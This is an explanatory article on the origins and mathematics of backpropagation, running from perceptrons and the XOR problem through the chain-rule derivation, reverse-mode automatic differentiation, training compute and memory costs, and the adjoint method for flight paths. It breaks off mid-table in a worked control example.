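# Backpropagation: where it came from and why it made deep neural networks trainable

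## What could neural networks not learn before backpropagation?

Backpropagation computes how fast an artificial neural network's error would change with each of its weights, in one backward pass from the output to the input. Training then uses those rates to adjust the weights. Several people worked out the procedure independently, and it became widely known in the mid-1980s. Neural networks that learn date back to the late 1950s, but the early ones had no general way to train a unit when nobody could name its correct output.

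### Units, weights and two rules from 1960

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products, and turns the sum into an output by means of its activation function. With inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, a unit computes

$$s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n, \qquad y = f(s).$$

In early networks, $f$ was usually a step function. A unit of this kind, called a threshold unit, outputs 1 if $s$ exceeds some threshold $\theta$ and 0 (in some designs −1) otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. The training data include the desired values of the output units for each input, but not those of the hidden units.

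Training a network means finding weights that make its outputs right, or nearly right. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the outputs are, and the gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. Gradient descent repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a family of networks called perceptrons. The basic model has sensory units, a middle layer of "association" units with fixed and usually random wiring, and response units whose incoming weights change with training. The perceptron rule leaves those weights unchanged when the response is right. If the unit outputs −1 and the target is +1, the rule adds the input values to the weights; in the opposite case, it subtracts them. Adding the inputs raises the weighted sum for that same input by $x_1^2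 + \dots + x_n^2$, and subtracting them lowers it by the same amount, so the correction always moves the sum in the right direction. Rosenblatt proved that the procedure reaches a correct set of weights after finitely many corrections, whenever one exists.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, at Stanford, published a different rule in the same year, 1960. It compares the target $t$ with the sum $s$, before the step, and takes half the squared difference as the loss:

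$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(t - s)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i} = -(t - s)\,x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(t - s)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, although according to Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, the rule was several months old before its inventors noticed. The loss surface has the shape of a bowl, so there is no bad valley to get stuck in.

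When the task is too hard for the unit, the perceptron rule never stops correcting and often leaves the unit with poor weights. The Widrow-Hoff rule settles on reasonable weights, but they may misclassify a few patterns that other weights would have got right. Both rules need a target $t$ for every unit they train, since without it there is no error to correct.

### Exclusive-or

For some tasks no weights will do, however good the rule. The standard example is exclusive-or, or XOR: the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a single threshold unit could compute it. Then its weights and threshold would have to satisfy four conditions:

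- input (0,0) gives 0, so $0 \le \theta$;
- input (1,0) gives 1, so $w_1 > \theta$;
- input (0,1) gives 1, so $w_2 > \theta$;
- input (1,1) gives 0, so $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$.

The middle two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so $w_1 + w_2 > \theta$, which contradicts the last condition. Geometrically, no straight line separates the two inputs that should give 1 from the two that should give 0. A single unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs. Widrow and Lehr note that with many inputs, it can compute only a small fraction of the possible functions.

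Adding one hidden unit is enough for a network to compute exclusive-or (XOR). In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) draw a network in which both inputs feed a hidden unit with weights of +1 and a threshold of 1.5. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5. It receives the two inputs directly, with weights of +1, and the hidden unit's output, with a weight of −2.

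| Inputs | Sum at hidden unit | Hidden output | Sum at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and it then keeps the output unit off. It serves as a third input to the output unit, and with it in place the perceptron rule could find the output weights by itself.

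But somebody had to choose the hidden unit's weights, and the training data do not determine what that unit should do. The network also computes XOR if the hidden unit has a threshold of 0.5 instead, so that it comes on when either input is on, and feeds the output unit with a weight of +2, while the direct weights are −1. For input (0,1), the hidden unit is off in the first solution and on in the second, so it has no single correct target. Its best output depends on later weights, which are still changing during training. Working out how much each weight or hidden unit contributed to an error is called the credit assignment problem, and neither rule from 1960 addresses it.

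### What Minsky and Papert proved

XOR looks like a toy problem, and an engineer could always add the missing feature by hand. Rosenblatt's random middle layer might even contain it by chance. In *Perceptrons* (1969), MIT researchers Minsky and Papert asked how much a network could compute with such features.

Their perceptron looks at a figure $X$ on a grid, the "retina". It has a set of feature detectors $\varphi$, each of which gives 1 or 0, and it answers yes if and only if

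$$\sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\,\varphi(X) > \theta.$$

Training can change the weights $\alpha_\varphi$ and the threshold, but not the detectors. The theorems therefore apply even to networks with a hidden layer, provided that layer does not learn. They need some limit on the detectors, because without one a single detector could compute the whole answer and the rest of the machine could copy it.

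Suppose each detector covers only a region of limited diameter. Minsky and Papert show that no such perceptron can compute whether a figure is connected (all in one piece). Take a long figure that is in two pieces and whose ends are too far apart for any detector to cover both. The figure can be chosen so that one particular change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves it in two pieces. Let $c$ be the weighted sum minus the threshold for the original figure, and let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts that the left and right changes add. Since no detector covers both ends, the two changes together add $a + b$. Correct answers require $c \le 0$, $c + a > 0$, $c + b > 0$ and $c + a + b \le 0$. The first and third conditions make $b$ positive, so $c + a + b > c + a > 0$, which contradicts the fourth. This is the same contradiction as for XOR, with the two ends of the figure in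 place of the two inputs.

The book extends the result to detectors that can read points anywhere on the retina, but only a limited number each. Detectors that read three points each are enough to recognize convexity, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when some point on the line between two of its points lies outside it. No fixed number is enough for connectedness. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* states, "There is no k for which connectedness is of order k." On a retina of 100 by 100 points with its opposite edges joined, the detectors would have to read many hundreds of points each. Minsky and Papert also saw little practical assurance in the convergence theorem, because a machine with finitely many settings could find a correct one by trying them all. The more important question is how fast the machine learns, and for some geometric tasks they found that the time grows faster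 than exponentially with the size of the retina.

These results don't establish whether hidden units can learn, and Minsky and Papert have much less to say about many-layered machines. They observe that a network without loops, whose units at each layer read only a limited number of inputs, can still compute only properties of limited order. Beyond that, they offer an opinion. They see no reason why the perceptron's virtues should carry over to many layers, and they speak of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" (quoted on the site Quotewise). O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The forecast was certainly wrong, but they presented it as intuition, called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem, and allowed that someone might yet find a powerful convergence theorem. Rumelhart and colleagues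 also credit them with pointing out that a large enough hidden layer can recode the inputs to support any mapping. The problem was that nobody had a dependable rule for finding the weights.

### Two attempts to train hidden units

People had been looking for such a rule since the early 1960s. Rosenblatt gave a chapter of his 1962 book to the problem, and he put it exactly: the desired response comes with the task, but "the desired state of the A-unit is unknown" (an A-unit is an association unit, hence a hidden one). His answer has a familiar name, the "back-propagating error correction procedure". It is not backpropagation in the modern sense, for it computes no derivatives. It guesses a target for each hidden unit, by chance and according to three rules:

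- If the unit is on, and its weight pushes a mistaken output unit further the wrong way, mark it for switching off, with probability $p_1$.
- If the unit is off, and its weight would push a mistaken output unit the right way, mark it for switching on, with probability $p_2$.
- If the unit is off and its weight would not help, mark it for switching on anyway, with a smaller probability $p_3$, so that no unit drops out for good.

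The marks from all the output units are added together, and the sign of the total serves as the hidden unit's error in an ordinary perceptron correction.

Rosenblatt used chance in assigning blame for errors because he had proved that a fixed rule can fail if it uses only the information available at a unit and its connections. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two output units, all its weights start equal, and each input must switch on a different output. The hidden units are in identical states, so a fixed rule gives them identical corrections and they stay identical forever. Unequal starting weights would also have removed this particular obstacle.

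He could then prove that, with probability 1, his procedure finds a solution in finite time, provided that a solution exists, every pattern keeps recurring and the output weights stay within bounds. This guarantee is weak because, as he remarked, changing every weight at random until the errors stop would also succeed in finite time if the weights have limits. In simulations, the networks had mixed results at telling horizontal bars from vertical ones. Small networks with 20 hidden units and 50 connections to each did better when the hidden layer could learn. But with high probabilities of change and low thresholds, the system became unstable, because the hidden layer moved to a new arrangement while the output layer was still adjusting to the old one. Rosenblatt had to make the hidden layer change more slowly, and he had no quantitative theory of how such networks would perform.

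Widrow's group developed the Madaline ("many Adalines", an Adaline being a single adaptive threshold unit), which had a first layer that learned and a second layer of fixed logic, such as a majority vote. Suppose that five units vote, the answer should be +1, and three of them output −1. One of those three has to change its vote, and the rule selects the one whose weighted sum is closest to zero, because it needs the smallest change in weights. The group built a machine with 1,000 weights that worked this way. A Madaline with two such units and a fixed AND can compute the complement of XOR, which, like XOR itself, is impossible for a single unit. The rule works because the second layer is fixed and known, which makes it possible to tell which votes to change to correct the answer. This is no longer possible when the second layer has to learn as well. Widrow and Lehr report that attempts to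 train several layers at once failed and that the group moved to adaptive filters, where the Widrow-Hoff rule found major commercial use in modems and telephone echo cancellers. According to *Historical sociology of neural network research* (Olazaran-Rodriguez, 1991), the scientific controversy had been settled against neural networks by the late 1960s.

### Why threshold units left nothing to differentiate

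Gradient descent can train a hidden unit without a target for it, using only the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's weights, but with threshold units this rate is useless. In the XOR network above, the hidden unit's sum for input (1,1) is 2, and its threshold is 1.5. Raising one of its weights from 1 to 1.01 makes the sum 2.01, but the hidden unit still outputs 1, so the network's output and the loss don't change. Lowering the weight also changes nothing until it reaches 0.5, where the hidden unit switches off and the network's answer becomes wrong. The loss is therefore flat except where it jumps. Where it is flat, the gradient is zero and gives no direction for changing the weights, and at a jump the derivative doesn't exist.

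Widrow and Hoff had avoided the step by measuring the error at the sum, before the threshold. This works for an output unit, but a hidden unit affects the loss only through its own step. Removing the step from hidden units does not help, because the output is then a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is just a weighted sum of the inputs and cannot compute XOR. Hidden units therefore need an activation function that is nonlinear but continuous.

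Replacing the threshold with a smooth function seems a small change in hindsight, and it is not entirely clear why it took so long. Part of the reason is how researchers pictured the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had modelled the neuron as a device that either fires or does not, and Rosenblatt called his own unit a direct descendant of theirs. He regarded the perceptron as a brain model first and a pattern recogniser second, so a unit that fired by degrees would have seemed a departure from his subject. Engineers had a more practical reason to keep the threshold, since a step takes less computation than a smooth curve, and Widrow was still looking for ways to train layers of threshold units in 1987. Rosenblatt's book does have a section on perceptrons whose response units give continuous outputs, but his procedure for hidden units keeps the threshold. In 1988 David Andes,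 of the US Naval Weapons Center, replaced the steps in the later Madaline rule with smooth S-shaped functions. Widrow and his students then recognised that the result was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation.

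## How does backpropagation compute a gradient, and what does it cost?

With smooth activation functions, the loss changes at a definite rate as any weight changes, even one deep inside the network. The chain rule of calculus gives that rate. If $a$ influences $b$ at one rate, and $b$ influences $c$ at another, then $a$ influences $c$ at the product of the two rates. A weight near the input affects the loss through many units in later layers, and the weights beside it act through many of the same units, so handling each weight separately would repeat the same calculations many times. Backpropagation avoids this by computing one number for each unit, the error signal, and reusing it for everything that feeds into that unit.

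### Deriving the method

Take a network in layers, with connections that run only from lower layers to higher ones. If $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, then unit $j$ computes

$$s_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i, \qquad y_j = f(s_j).$$

For the first hidden layer, the $y_i$ are simply the inputs. A threshold needs no special treatment, because an extra unit whose output is always 1 can supply it through an ordinary weight, called a bias. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, use the sigmoid as their activation function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

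$$f(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad f'(s) = f(s)\,\bigl(1 - f(s)\bigr).$$

The slope is easy to compute because its formula uses only the output the unit has already produced. Any other function with a bounded derivative would also work.

The forward pass applies these equations one layer at a time, from the input up, and ends with the loss. For output units $k$ with targets $t_k$, the loss here is half the sum of the squared errors:

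$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (y_k - t_k)^2.$$

The backward pass computes the error signal of every unit, which is the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's summed input:

$$\delta_j = \frac{\partial E}{\partial s_j}.$$

For an output unit this is easy. A small change $\varepsilon$ in $s_k$ changes the output by $f'(s_k)\,\varepsilon$, and the loss by $(y_k - t_k)$ times as much, so

$$\delta_k = (y_k - t_k)\,f'(s_k).$$

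Now take a hidden unit $j$ in the layer below, and change its sum by $\varepsilon$. Its output changes by $f'(s_j)\,\varepsilon$. Each unit $k$ that receives this output then has its own sum changed by $w_{kj}\,f'(s_j)\,\varepsilon$, and $\delta_k$ is precisely the rate at which the loss responds to such a change. Adding up the effects through all the units $k$ gives

$$\delta_j = f'(s_j) \sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k.$$

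This recursion is the core of backpropagation. It uses the same weights as the forward pass to compute each layer's error signals from those of the layer above. Repeating it gives the error signals for every hidden layer, down to the first.

The derivatives for the weights follow in one more step. Raising $w_{ji}$ by $\varepsilon$ raises $s_j$ by $y_i\,\varepsilon$, so

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \delta_j\,y_i.$$

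Each derivative is the error signal $\delta$ of the receiving unit times the activity coming in along the connection. For an output unit with no activation function, $\delta$ is $s - t$, and the formula becomes the derivative used in the Widrow-Hoff rule of 1960.

Hidden units therefore don't need targets. An error signal only has to be correct for the current weights, and the next pass computes a new one.

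The gradient of the total loss over several training examples is the sum of the gradients for each example. Backpropagation computes this gradient, and gradient descent then uses it to change the weights.

### A worked example

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit is enough to show every step. All three units use the sigmoid and have no biases. The first hidden unit has weights (0.5, −0.5), the second has weights (−0.5, 0.5), and the output unit has weights (1, −1). The input is (1, 0) and the target is 1, as in XOR.

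The forward pass gives:

- first hidden unit: $s_1 = 0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, so $y_1 = 0.6225$;
- second hidden unit: $s_2 = -0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = -0.5$, so $y_2 = 0.3775$;
- output unit: $s_o = 0.6225 - 0.3775 = 0.245$, so $y_o = 0.561$;
- loss: $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.561 - 1)^2 = 0.0964$.

The backward pass starts at the output and works down:

- output unit: $\delta_o = (0.561 - 1) \times 0.561 \times 0.439 = -0.108$;
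- first hidden unit: $\delta_1 = 0.6225 \times 0.3775 \times 1 \times (-0.108) = -0.0254$;
- second hidden unit: $\delta_2 = 0.3775 \times 0.6225 \times (-1) \times (-0.108) = +0.0254$.

The output is too low. The first hidden unit raises the output, so increasing that unit's input sum would lower the loss, and its error signal is negative. The second hidden unit lowers the output, so its error signal is positive. Both signals are only about a quarter as large as the output's error signal, because the slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25. This shrinkage becomes a serious problem in networks with many layers.

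Multiplying each error signal by the incoming activity gives the gradient:

| Weight | Error signal × incoming activity | Derivative of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | −0.0254 × 1 | −0.0254 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | −0.0254 × 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 0.0254 × 1 | 0.0254 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 0.0254 × 0 | 0 |
| Hidden 1 to output | −0.108 × 0.6225 | −0.0673 |
| Hidden 2 to output | −0.108 × 0.3775 | −0.0408 |

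The two zeros make sense, since the second input is off and its weights have no influence on this example.

We can check the result without calculus by changing a weight slightly. The weight from input 1 to hidden unit 1 is 0.5. If we raise it to 0.51, keep everything else the same, and run the forward pass again, the loss falls from 0.0963932 to 0.0961396. Dividing that change of −0.0002536 by 0.01 gives a rate of −0.02536, while backpropagation gives −0.02541. The two differ slightly because the loss is a curve and 0.01 is not an infinitely small step.

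One step of gradient descent with a step size of $\eta = 1$ changes the four weights that have nonzero derivatives. The output rises from 0.561 to 0.578, and the loss falls from 0.0964 to 0.0891.

### From layers to any graph of steps

Nothing in this derivation depends on the layers. It works for any calculation that consists of differentiable steps, each using the results of earlier ones. The general method is called the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and several people had found it before it became popular for neural networks. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains it with a calculation of three steps, which starts from two inputs, $u_0$ and $u_1$:

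$$u_2 = \varphi_2(u_0, u_1), \qquad u_3 = \varphi_3(u_1, u_2), \qquad u_4 = \varphi_4(u_2, u_3).$$

Write $d_{ij}$ for the rate at which $u_i$ changes with $u_j$ when only that one step is taken into account. To find how the result $u_4$ depends on an input, one can trace every path from the input to the result, multiply the rates along each path, and add up the products. Two paths lead from $u_0$ to $u_4$, and three from $u_1$:

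$$\frac{\partial u_4}{\partial u_0} = d_{42}d_{20} + d_{43}d_{32}d_{20},$$

$$\frac{\partial u_4}{\partial u_1} = d_{42}d_{21} + d_{43}d_{32}d_{21} + d_{43}d_{31}.$$

This takes seven multiplications, some of them redundant. The product $d_{43}d_{32}$ appears in both lines, because paths from both inputs run through $u_2$ and then $u_3$. Reverse mode computes the shared part once. Let $\bar u_j$ be the derivative of the final result with respect to $u_j$. Then $\bar u_4 = 1$, and the rest follow in backward order:

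$$\bar u_3 = d_{43}, \qquad \bar u_2 = d_{42} + \bar u_3 d_{32},$$

$$\bar u_1 = \bar u_2 d_{21} + \bar u_3 d_{31}, \qquad \bar u_0 = \bar u_2 d_{20}.$$

The calculation now takes four multiplications, and its last two lines give the derivatives for both inputs. The rule for each $u_j$ is to take every later value that uses $u_j$ directly, multiply that value's derivative by the rate at which the value changes with $u_j$, and add the products. The recursion for hidden units is the same rule, with the weighted sum and the activation function combined into one step.

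Saving three multiplications hardly matters, but the number of paths typically grows exponentially with depth. Between a single input and a single output, ten hidden layers of 100 units each contain $100^{10}$ paths, or a hundred billion billion, but only about 90,000 connections. The backward pass uses each connection once. This order of calculation doesn't always require the fewest operations. Griewank notes that finding the minimum is NP-hard in general, meaning no efficient method is known. For a single loss, though, working backward takes few enough operations that there is little reason to look for the minimum.

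Reverse mode can handle programs with loops and branches as well as simple formulas, because each run of a program carries out a definite list of arithmetic operations, and reverse mode can go back through that list. Software such as PyTorch builds on this, as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues describe in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (2015). The programmer writes only the forward calculation, and the software supplies the backward pass.

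### Why the calculation runs backward

Derivatives can also travel forward, together with the values. Baydin and colleagues compare the two directions on the function

$$y = \ln x_1 + x_1x_2 - \sin x_2$$

at the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. Forward mode begins by choosing an input, say $x_1$, and setting its rate of change to 1 and that of $x_2$ to 0. Each step then computes a rate along with its value. The logarithm changes at a rate of $1/2$, the product at a rate of 5, and the sine at a rate of 0, so $y$ changes at a rate of 5.5. This is exact, and it needs no stored values, because each rate uses only what the calculation has just produced. But it answers the question for $x_1$ alone. The derivative for $x_2$ needs another run, with the starting rates swapped.

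Reverse mode starts at $y$, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works backward. The derivative of $y$ is 1 with respect to the logarithm and the product, and −1 with respect to the sine. For $x_1$, the logarithm contributes $1/2$ and the product contributes 5, so the derivative is 5.5. In the same pass, the product contributes 2 for $x_2$ and the sine contributes $-\cos 5$, so the derivative is about 1.716.

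So forward mode needs one run per input, and reverse mode needs one run per output. In training, the "inputs" in this sense are the network's weights, which may number in the billions, and the only output is the loss. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) describes forward mode as comparable to numerical nudging for such functions, and says this is why almost nobody trains networks with it. The exception it names is training recurrent networks on continuous streams of data. The units in these networks feed back into one another over time, and a continuous stream has no end from which to start a backward pass.

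The backward calculation keeps one number per unit and passes this list through one layer of weights after another. With 1,000 units in each layer, this takes about a million multiplications per layer. A forward calculation starting from a layer of 1,000 units would have to track how every unit in later layers responds to each of those 1,000, which would take about a billion multiplications per layer.

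### The cheap gradient principle

Suppose a loss depends on $n$ weights, and a computer can evaluate it but has no formula for its derivatives. The obvious way to estimate the gradient is finite differences, which means nudging each weight in turn, as in the check above. This takes $n + 1$ evaluations, one for the starting point and one for each weight. According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, it seemed almost obvious until the 1980s that a gradient of $n$ numbers must take about $n$ times as much computation as the function itself. Griewank quotes the optimisation researcher Philip Wolfe, who in 1982 called this "a common misconception" and put the usual ratio at 1.5.

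Reverse mode computes the whole gradient with at most a small constant multiple of the work of one evaluation, however many weights there are. This is now known as the cheap gradient principle. It holds because each step of the forward calculation leads to one backward step of similar size. If the forward step is a multiplication, $c = ab$, the backward step adds $\bar c\,b$ to $\bar a$ and $\bar c\,a$ to $\bar b$, which brings the total from one multiplication to three. An addition takes less work, since $\bar c$ passes to both inputs unchanged. Because the work for each step grows by at most a small constant factor, so does the total.

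The exact constant depends on what one counts:

- Griewank gives a ratio of exactly 3 for calculations built from polynomial operations, if only multiplications count.
- *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents a theorem that Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved in 1983, by which the gradient of a polynomial takes at most 5 times as many operations as the polynomial.
- Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed limit of 6 for general programs, with 2 to 3 as the typical range.
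- Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, prove a limit of 6 for functions with kinks, where the ordinary derivative doesn't exist at every point, provided that the functions meet certain conditions.

None of these limits grows with $n$. Baydin and colleagues also timed the three methods on a formula from the thermodynamics of fluid mixtures that can have any number of variables. The table gives the time to compute the gradient as a multiple of the time to compute the function.

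| Method | 1 variable | 8 variables | 22 variables | 50 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 1.08 | 6.93 | 17.15 | 28.63 |
| Forward mode | 1.34 | 2.66 | 4.54 | 7.69 |
| Reverse mode | 1.52 | 2.16 | 2.31 | 1.96 |

With one variable, reverse mode is the slowest of the three because it has to keep records for the backward pass. With 50 variables, it is by far the fastest, and its running time has stayed at about twice that of the function. These timings come from one function on one machine and don't match the operation counts exactly (51 evaluations should take more than 28.63 times as long as one), but the trend is clear.

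Finite differences are also inaccurate. A large nudge gives the average slope over a stretch of the curve, not the slope at the point. A tiny nudge means subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and rounding errors swamp the difference. Baydin and colleagues think that neural networks could tolerate such errors, and that the main obstacle is the number of evaluations.

### A billion weights

In the forward pass of a large network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per example, or 2 operations. The backward pass takes 4 operations per weight. Two come from the recursion, which multiplies the weight by an error signal and adds the product to a sum. The other two come from computing the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, which means multiplying an error signal by an activity and adding the product to a total over the examples. *All the Transformer Math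 You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, derives the same figures for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, where an "example" is one token (a word or part of a word). Training therefore takes about 6 operations per weight per token.

A network with a billion weights needs 2 billion operations for a forward pass and 6 billion for the forward and backward passes together. Finite differences would need a billion and one forward passes, or about $2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and would give a less accurate gradient. On a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, backpropagation would take 6 millionths of a second and finite differences would take 33 minutes. These times are for one example in one training step, and training takes a great many steps.

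The counts of 2 operations forward and 4 backward are approximate. The research organisation Epoch AI worked through the operations layer by layer and checked the results with software that counts them. The lowest layer of weights needs only as many operations backward as forward, because nothing below it needs an error signal. When each update uses only a few examples, changing the weights adds noticeably to the work, and the ratio of backward to forward operations can approach 3 to 1. Epoch AI produced both extremes with small, specially built networks, but the ratio was close to 2 to 1 for deep networks that process many examples at a time. In transformers, the counts also leave out the operations that compare tokens with one another, because these involve no weights. How To Scale Your Model estimates that these operations outnumber the rest only when a text is longer than eight times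 the width of the network, or about 64,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000.

### Many outputs are not equally cheap

The principle holds for a single output. If a function has $m$ outputs and one wants the derivative of each of them with respect to every input, reverse mode needs $m$ backward passes. No cleverer method can avoid this in general, and Griewank has a short example to prove it. Take fixed lists of numbers $a$ (of length $n$) and $b$ (of length $m$), and let

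$$F(x) = b\,\sin(a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n).$$

With a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, evaluating $F$ takes about 2,000 multiplications, a thousand to form the sum and a thousand to multiply its sine by the entries of $b$. But the table of derivatives has a million entries, usually all different, so just writing them down takes a million steps.

This limit doesn't hinder ordinary training. A language model may have tens of thousands of outputs, one for each token it might produce next, but the loss combines them into a single number before the backward pass begins. The limit matters more for methods that use second derivatives, which measure how the slope changes. The gradient is a function with as many outputs as there are weights, so a billion weights have a table of a billion billion second derivatives. Multiplying this table by one chosen list of numbers still takes little compute.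 Baydin and colleagues explain how to compute the product by running forward mode and then reverse mode on the result, without forming the table.

### The cost in memory

The operation counts don't include memory, and backpropagation needs more of it than forward mode or finite differences. The formula $\delta_j\,y_i$ contains the activity $y_i$, and the recursion contains the slope $f'(s_j)$, so the backward pass uses values from the forward pass, in reverse order. A network used only for prediction can discard each layer's outputs once the next layer has used them. During training, it has to keep them until the backward pass has used them. In the worked example this meant storing three numbers. In general, Griewank writes, the memory for a simple version of reverse mode grows with the number of operations in the forward calculation.

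For large models, these stored values, called activations, can take up far more memory than the weights. Unlike the weights, they also grow with the number of examples or tokens in each step. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of a model with 64 layers, a width of 8,192 and 4 million tokens per step. With roughly 20 lists of numbers stored per layer for each token, and 2 bytes per number, the activations take up 84 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of more than a thousand of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips.

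The usual remedy is checkpointing: keep some of the activations, throw away the rest, and compute them again when the backward pass gets there. Specialists in automatic differentiation already knew the idea when Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, turned it into a general method for deep networks. They cut a network of $n$ layers into $k$ equal segments and store only the output of each segment. On the way back, they take the segments one at a time, rerun the forward pass from the nearest stored output, use the recovered activations, and discard them. At any moment the memory holds $k$ segment outputs and the activations of one segment, about

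$$k + \frac{n}{k}$$

layers' worth in total. This is smallest when $k = \sqrt{n}$. For 100 layers, that means ten segments of ten layers, and storage for about 20 layers instead of 100.

This method requires one additional forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a training step goes from about three units of computation to four, an increase of about a third. In an experiment with a 1,000-layer image network, Chen and colleagues reduced the memory from 48 gigabytes to 7. Applying the method again within each segment reduces memory further, so that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of layers. But this recursive version repeats the forward calculation many times, and its inventors doubted that people would commonly use it.

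Recomputing everything is wasteful, because some activations take up a lot of memory but very little time to compute. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) proposes discarding only those, and estimates that this saves 70% of the activation memory for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. *TapeSAC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that large models need checkpointing even when the work is spread over many chips, and that the standard tools still recompute values the backward pass doesn't use. For example, the derivative of a sum, unlike that of a product, doesn't depend on the numbers involved, so a slow multiplication whose result only goes into a sum doesn't need to be repeated. Their system traces which values the backward pass will use and chooses what to store based on measured resource use. Over 500 steps of real training, it took 8 to 11%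 less time than full checkpointing.

All of these methods leave the gradient unchanged. Ahmed and Oyallon (2026), in *Know What You Need*, reduce computation by approximating it. Their first forward pass is exact and records which parts of each layer contribute most to the result. The recomputation and the backward pass then use only those parts. On a language model with 488 million weights, keeping two-thirds of the parts reduced computation to the amount needed for training without checkpointing. It also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 2.5%. Shrinking the model until ordinary checkpointing used the same amount of computation raised perplexity by 4.4%.

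## What versions of the method existed before 1971?

In the early 1960s, aerospace engineers computed gradients with a backward pass to plan flight paths. In 1970 a student in Helsinki who was studying rounding errors wrote down the general version, which works for any calculation. Meanwhile, a few researchers on learning machines wanted to train networks with several layers, and Shun'ichi Amari in Japan proposed using gradient descent.

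### Flight paths and the adjoint method

Optimal control is the study of how to steer a system over time so that some quantity, such as fuel use or flight time, comes out as small as possible. The system has a state $x(t)$, such as an aircraft's position and speed, and the engineer chooses a control $u(t)$, such as the angle of its nose. The laws of motion say how the state changes, and the loss combines a penalty $A$ on the final state with costs $L$ that build up along the way:

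$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, u), \qquad J = A(x(T)) + \int_0^T L(x, u)\,dt.$$

In the 1950s the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues found conditions that every optimal control must satisfy. They involve a second quantity, the adjoint $p(t)$, which is the rate at which $J$ would change if something nudged the state at time $t$. It obeys

$$p(T) = \frac{\partial A}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} - p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}.$$

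The value of the adjoint is known at the end of the flight, so it is natural to solve its equation backward in time. If the loss depends only on the final state, the adjoint at time zero is the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting state. Griewank writes that this has been well understood since Pontryagin, and that the calculation takes at most about twice the work of the forward calculation.

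Pontryagin's conditions describe an optimal path but don't provide a way to find it. The state must be right at the start, the adjoint must be right at the end, and the control must be the best choice at every moment in between. One approach is to guess the adjoint's starting value, run both equations forward, and correct the guess if the adjoint ends up wrong. A small error in the guess can grow enormously by the end, and the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Variational calculus, numerical methods of* lists this instability among the difficulties.

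Henry Kelley (1960) and Arthur Bryson (1961) independently developed a more forgiving procedure. Start with any control, even a poor one. Run the state forward and store it, run the adjoint backward, and use the two together to find how the loss changes with the control at each moment:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} + p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}.$$

Bryson and his colleagues used repeated steps of gradient descent on the control to find the fastest climb for an interceptor carrying a Raytheon missile. In 1963 he and Yu-Chi Ho taught a two-week course on the subject at Harvard to about 100 engineers.

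A cart on a track shows how the procedure works. The cart starts at rest, and a motor gives it a push $u_t$ in each of three one-second steps. In each step, the position increases by the current speed and the speed increases by the push:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t.$$

The cart should end up 10 metres away and standing still, so the loss is $J = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_3 - 10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_3^2$. Suppose all three pushes start at 1. The forward pass fills in the second and third columns of the table from the top down, and the backward pass fills in the last two from the bottom up.

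| Time | Position | Speed | Adjoint of position | Adjoint of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −7 | −18 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −7 | −11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −7 | −4 |
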